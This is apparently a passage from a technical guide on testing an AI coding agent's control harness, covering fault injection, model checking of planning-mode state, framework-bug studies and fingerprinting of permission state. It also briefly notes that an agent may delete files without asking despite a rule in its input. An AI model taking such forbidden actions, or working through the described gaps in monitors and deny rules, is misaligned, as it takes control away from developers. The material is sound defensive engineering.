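*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure at a chosen moment to see how the software recovers. Three faults are especially useful for testing the release agent.

The first is killing the process between two steps and restarting it. When the agent uses its approval, the harness claims the approval, marks the deployment as started, sends the request and records the result, so the test covers three gaps. Each time, the stand-in should end up with exactly one deployment, unless the harness stops to ask the developer. The test should use a kill signal that the program can't catch, because an ordinary exception may trigger clean-up code that wouldn't run in a power failure. The harness should also pause at a named point before the kill, since a timer will sometimes miss the gap.

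The second case is an answer delivered twice. The test pauses two processes after both have read the approval as unused, then releases them together. It has to count claims on the approval as well as deployments, because an idempotency key can prevent a second deployment even when the approval has been used twice.

The third test is to remove a settings file while the agent is paused. The harness should detect that the deny rule is gone and prompt the user. The team should repeat the test with a file cut off halfway and with one that is empty but valid. The empty file is the hardest case because it loads without an error, so the harness can detect the loss only by comparing the new rules with the old ones.

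Tests should also inject faults into the monitor. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of fault: a malformed reply, an empty reply, an HTTP error, a dropped connection and no answer for 100 seconds. Both products blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. If a test ended sooner, the tester would see that the action hadn't run and could wrongly conclude that the harness had refused it.

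### Checking every order of events

Fault injection covers only the moments that somebody thought to test. In *model checking*, a program examines every state that a simplified description of the software can reach and looks for forbidden ones. The "model" is this description, not a language model.

The following description of planning mode has four states:

```python
next_states = {
    "free":    ["unsaved"],        # developer selects planning
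    "unsaved": ["saved", "lost"],  # harness saves it, or crashes and resumes
    "saved":   ["saved", "free"],  # crash and resume, or developer lifts it
    "lost":    [],                 # agent can edit, though nobody allowed it
}

def find_path(start, forbidden):
    paths, seen = [[start]], {start}
    for path in paths:
        if path[-1] == forbidden:
            return path
        for state in next_states[path[-1]]:
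            if state not in seen:
                seen.add(state)
                paths.append(path + [state])
```

Calling `find_path("free", "lost")` returns a *counterexample*, the shortest route to the forbidden state: free, unsaved, lost. In this route, the developer selects planning mode, the process crashes before the harness has saved the choice, and the resumed agent can edit files. The harness can prevent this by saving the mode before telling the developer that it is on. With that change, "free" leads directly to "saved" in the description, and the search finds no route to "lost".

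A person can find this fault among four states without a program, but six constraints with four states each give 4,096 combinations, and a second process or a rollback multiplies that number. Tools for languages such as TLA+ can search millions of states. A small description can still be useful. The smallest version of Khan's model had 59 distinct states, and the checker found, within six steps, each fault that Khan switched on.

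Model checking can't show that the code matches the description, so each counterexample should become a fault-injection test on the real harness. In this case, the test would kill the process just after the developer selects planning mode.

### What studies of framework bugs found

Bug reports give some idea of which faults to look for first. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined 5,669 reports from the public trackers of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. In a sample of 1,000 reports, 10.6% came from errors in converting data to or from its saved form, and another 4% came from faults in keeping long-term state consistent. The most common symptom was a wrong or missing result, at 76%, while only 5.5% of reports described a crash.

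A test that only waits for an error message would then miss most faults. But *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) found crashes or errors in 54% of 409 fixed bugs from a similar set of frameworks. Much of the gap probably arises because Zhang and colleagues counted any exception, while Zhu and colleagues counted only failures that stopped the program from starting, running or doing its main job. The samples also differ, since Zhang and colleagues included only bugs that developers fixed. Neither study measures how often faults occur, and both will have missed silent faults that no user noticed, which could easily include a lost restriction.

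Zhang and colleagues also found bugs in which the framework silently ignores a user's setting, a symptom close to a lost constraint. These made up 14 of the 409 bugs. One LangChain user asked for four graphics processors and the framework used none. Of 101 bugs triggered by a particular operation, 23 involved saving or loading a component, and 8 involved running the same task again, sometimes because state remained from the earlier run. Developers added a test with only 44% of their fixes, so a fixed bug may well return.

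Developers can often adapt a test from one framework to another. Zhang and colleagues searched other frameworks for counterparts to 35 of the bugs and found them for 16. They adapted one AutoGen bug to LangChain, where a saved chat history lost the details of the model's tool calls. An agent that resumed from such a history would have an incomplete record of what it had done.

For this kind of fault, Zhu and colleagues recommend round-trip tests, which save the state, load it and check that nothing has changed. For the release agent, the check should cover every restriction, the status of each approval and the exact wording of the chat rules.

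Automated tools can find silent faults too. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) generated valid but unusual calls to LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, and checks on what each call should do. When a check failed, an AI agent read the source code and documentation and ran further tests to decide whether the framework was at fault. This uncovered 40 unknown bugs, 32 of them silent, and developers confirmed 30. Four existing testing tools reported none. Eight of the bugs affected stored memory and data, eight affected workflows, and six affected data formats and configuration, where a field could silently disappear.

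One of the bugs was in LlamaIndex, which stored each relation in a graph as a Python list but checked for duplicates by comparing it with a tuple. A list never equals a tuple in Python, so the framework stored the same relation twice. The same fault could do real damage in a harness that keeps used approvals as tuples. Saving tuples with Python's standard JSON format and loading them back turns them into lists, so no approval would look used after the harness reloaded them. A test within a single process wouldn't reveal this.

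*LogicHunter* contains less about transitions themselves. Long and colleagues note that their method is less suited to faults that depend on several functions together or on external state, and resuming an agent usually involves both.

### Comparing fingerprints in production

Tests before release can't cover every settings file and machine the agent will encounter, so the harness should check its own control state at every transition. It lists everything in force, in a fixed order and without details such as timestamps, and computes a hash of the text. This hash, or *fingerprint*, changes if any part of the text changes.

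The harness has to build the record from what it has loaded, because a rule in a file may not be in force. It also needs a fingerprint from before the transition. Because crashes happen without warning, it should log a new record whenever the control state changes, on a server that the agent can't alter and that rollbacks don't revert.

A hash shows only that something has changed, so the log needs the full record as well. Suppose the deny rule disappeared from the project's settings over the weekend:

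```text
transition:       resume, Monday 9:00
mode:             plan -> plan
deny rules:       psql -> none                wider
approval A-12:    unused -> lapsed            narrower
chat rules:       1 pinned -> 1 pinned, same words
bypass mode:      forbidden -> forbidden
monitor:          Sonnet 5 -> Sonnet 5
model:            Opus 5.5 -> Opus 5.5
policy version:   41 -> 42
fingerprint:      9f3c... -> 71ab...
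authorised by:    no matching change found
result:           stopped, developer asked
```

The harness compares the two records field by field. The agent's permissions have widened if a restriction is missing, a grant has been added, the sandbox is looser, or a used approval is now marked unused. Permission modes have no single order from strict to loose, so the harness treats any change of mode as a possible widening. For each actual or possible widening, it looks for an authorised cause, such as a reviewed commit that removed the deny rule. If it finds one, it logs the cause and continues. Otherwise, it stops before the model takes a turn.

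Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions don't need to stop it, but the developer should still see them.

There can be a problem even when the fingerprint is unchanged. The same rule may protect nothing on a new machine. A sandbox recorded as on may fail to block anything, so it is worth running one or two harmless probes after each transition. The record also omits anything its designer forgot to include, such as the connection to a logging service.

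Above all, a fingerprint can't show whether the model obeys. The deletion rule can be in the model's input, word for word, while the agent deletes files without asking. In production, the team can look for this only in the agent's actions, by searching a log of its tool calls for deletions it didn't ask about first. Each one the team finds can become a new real-model test.
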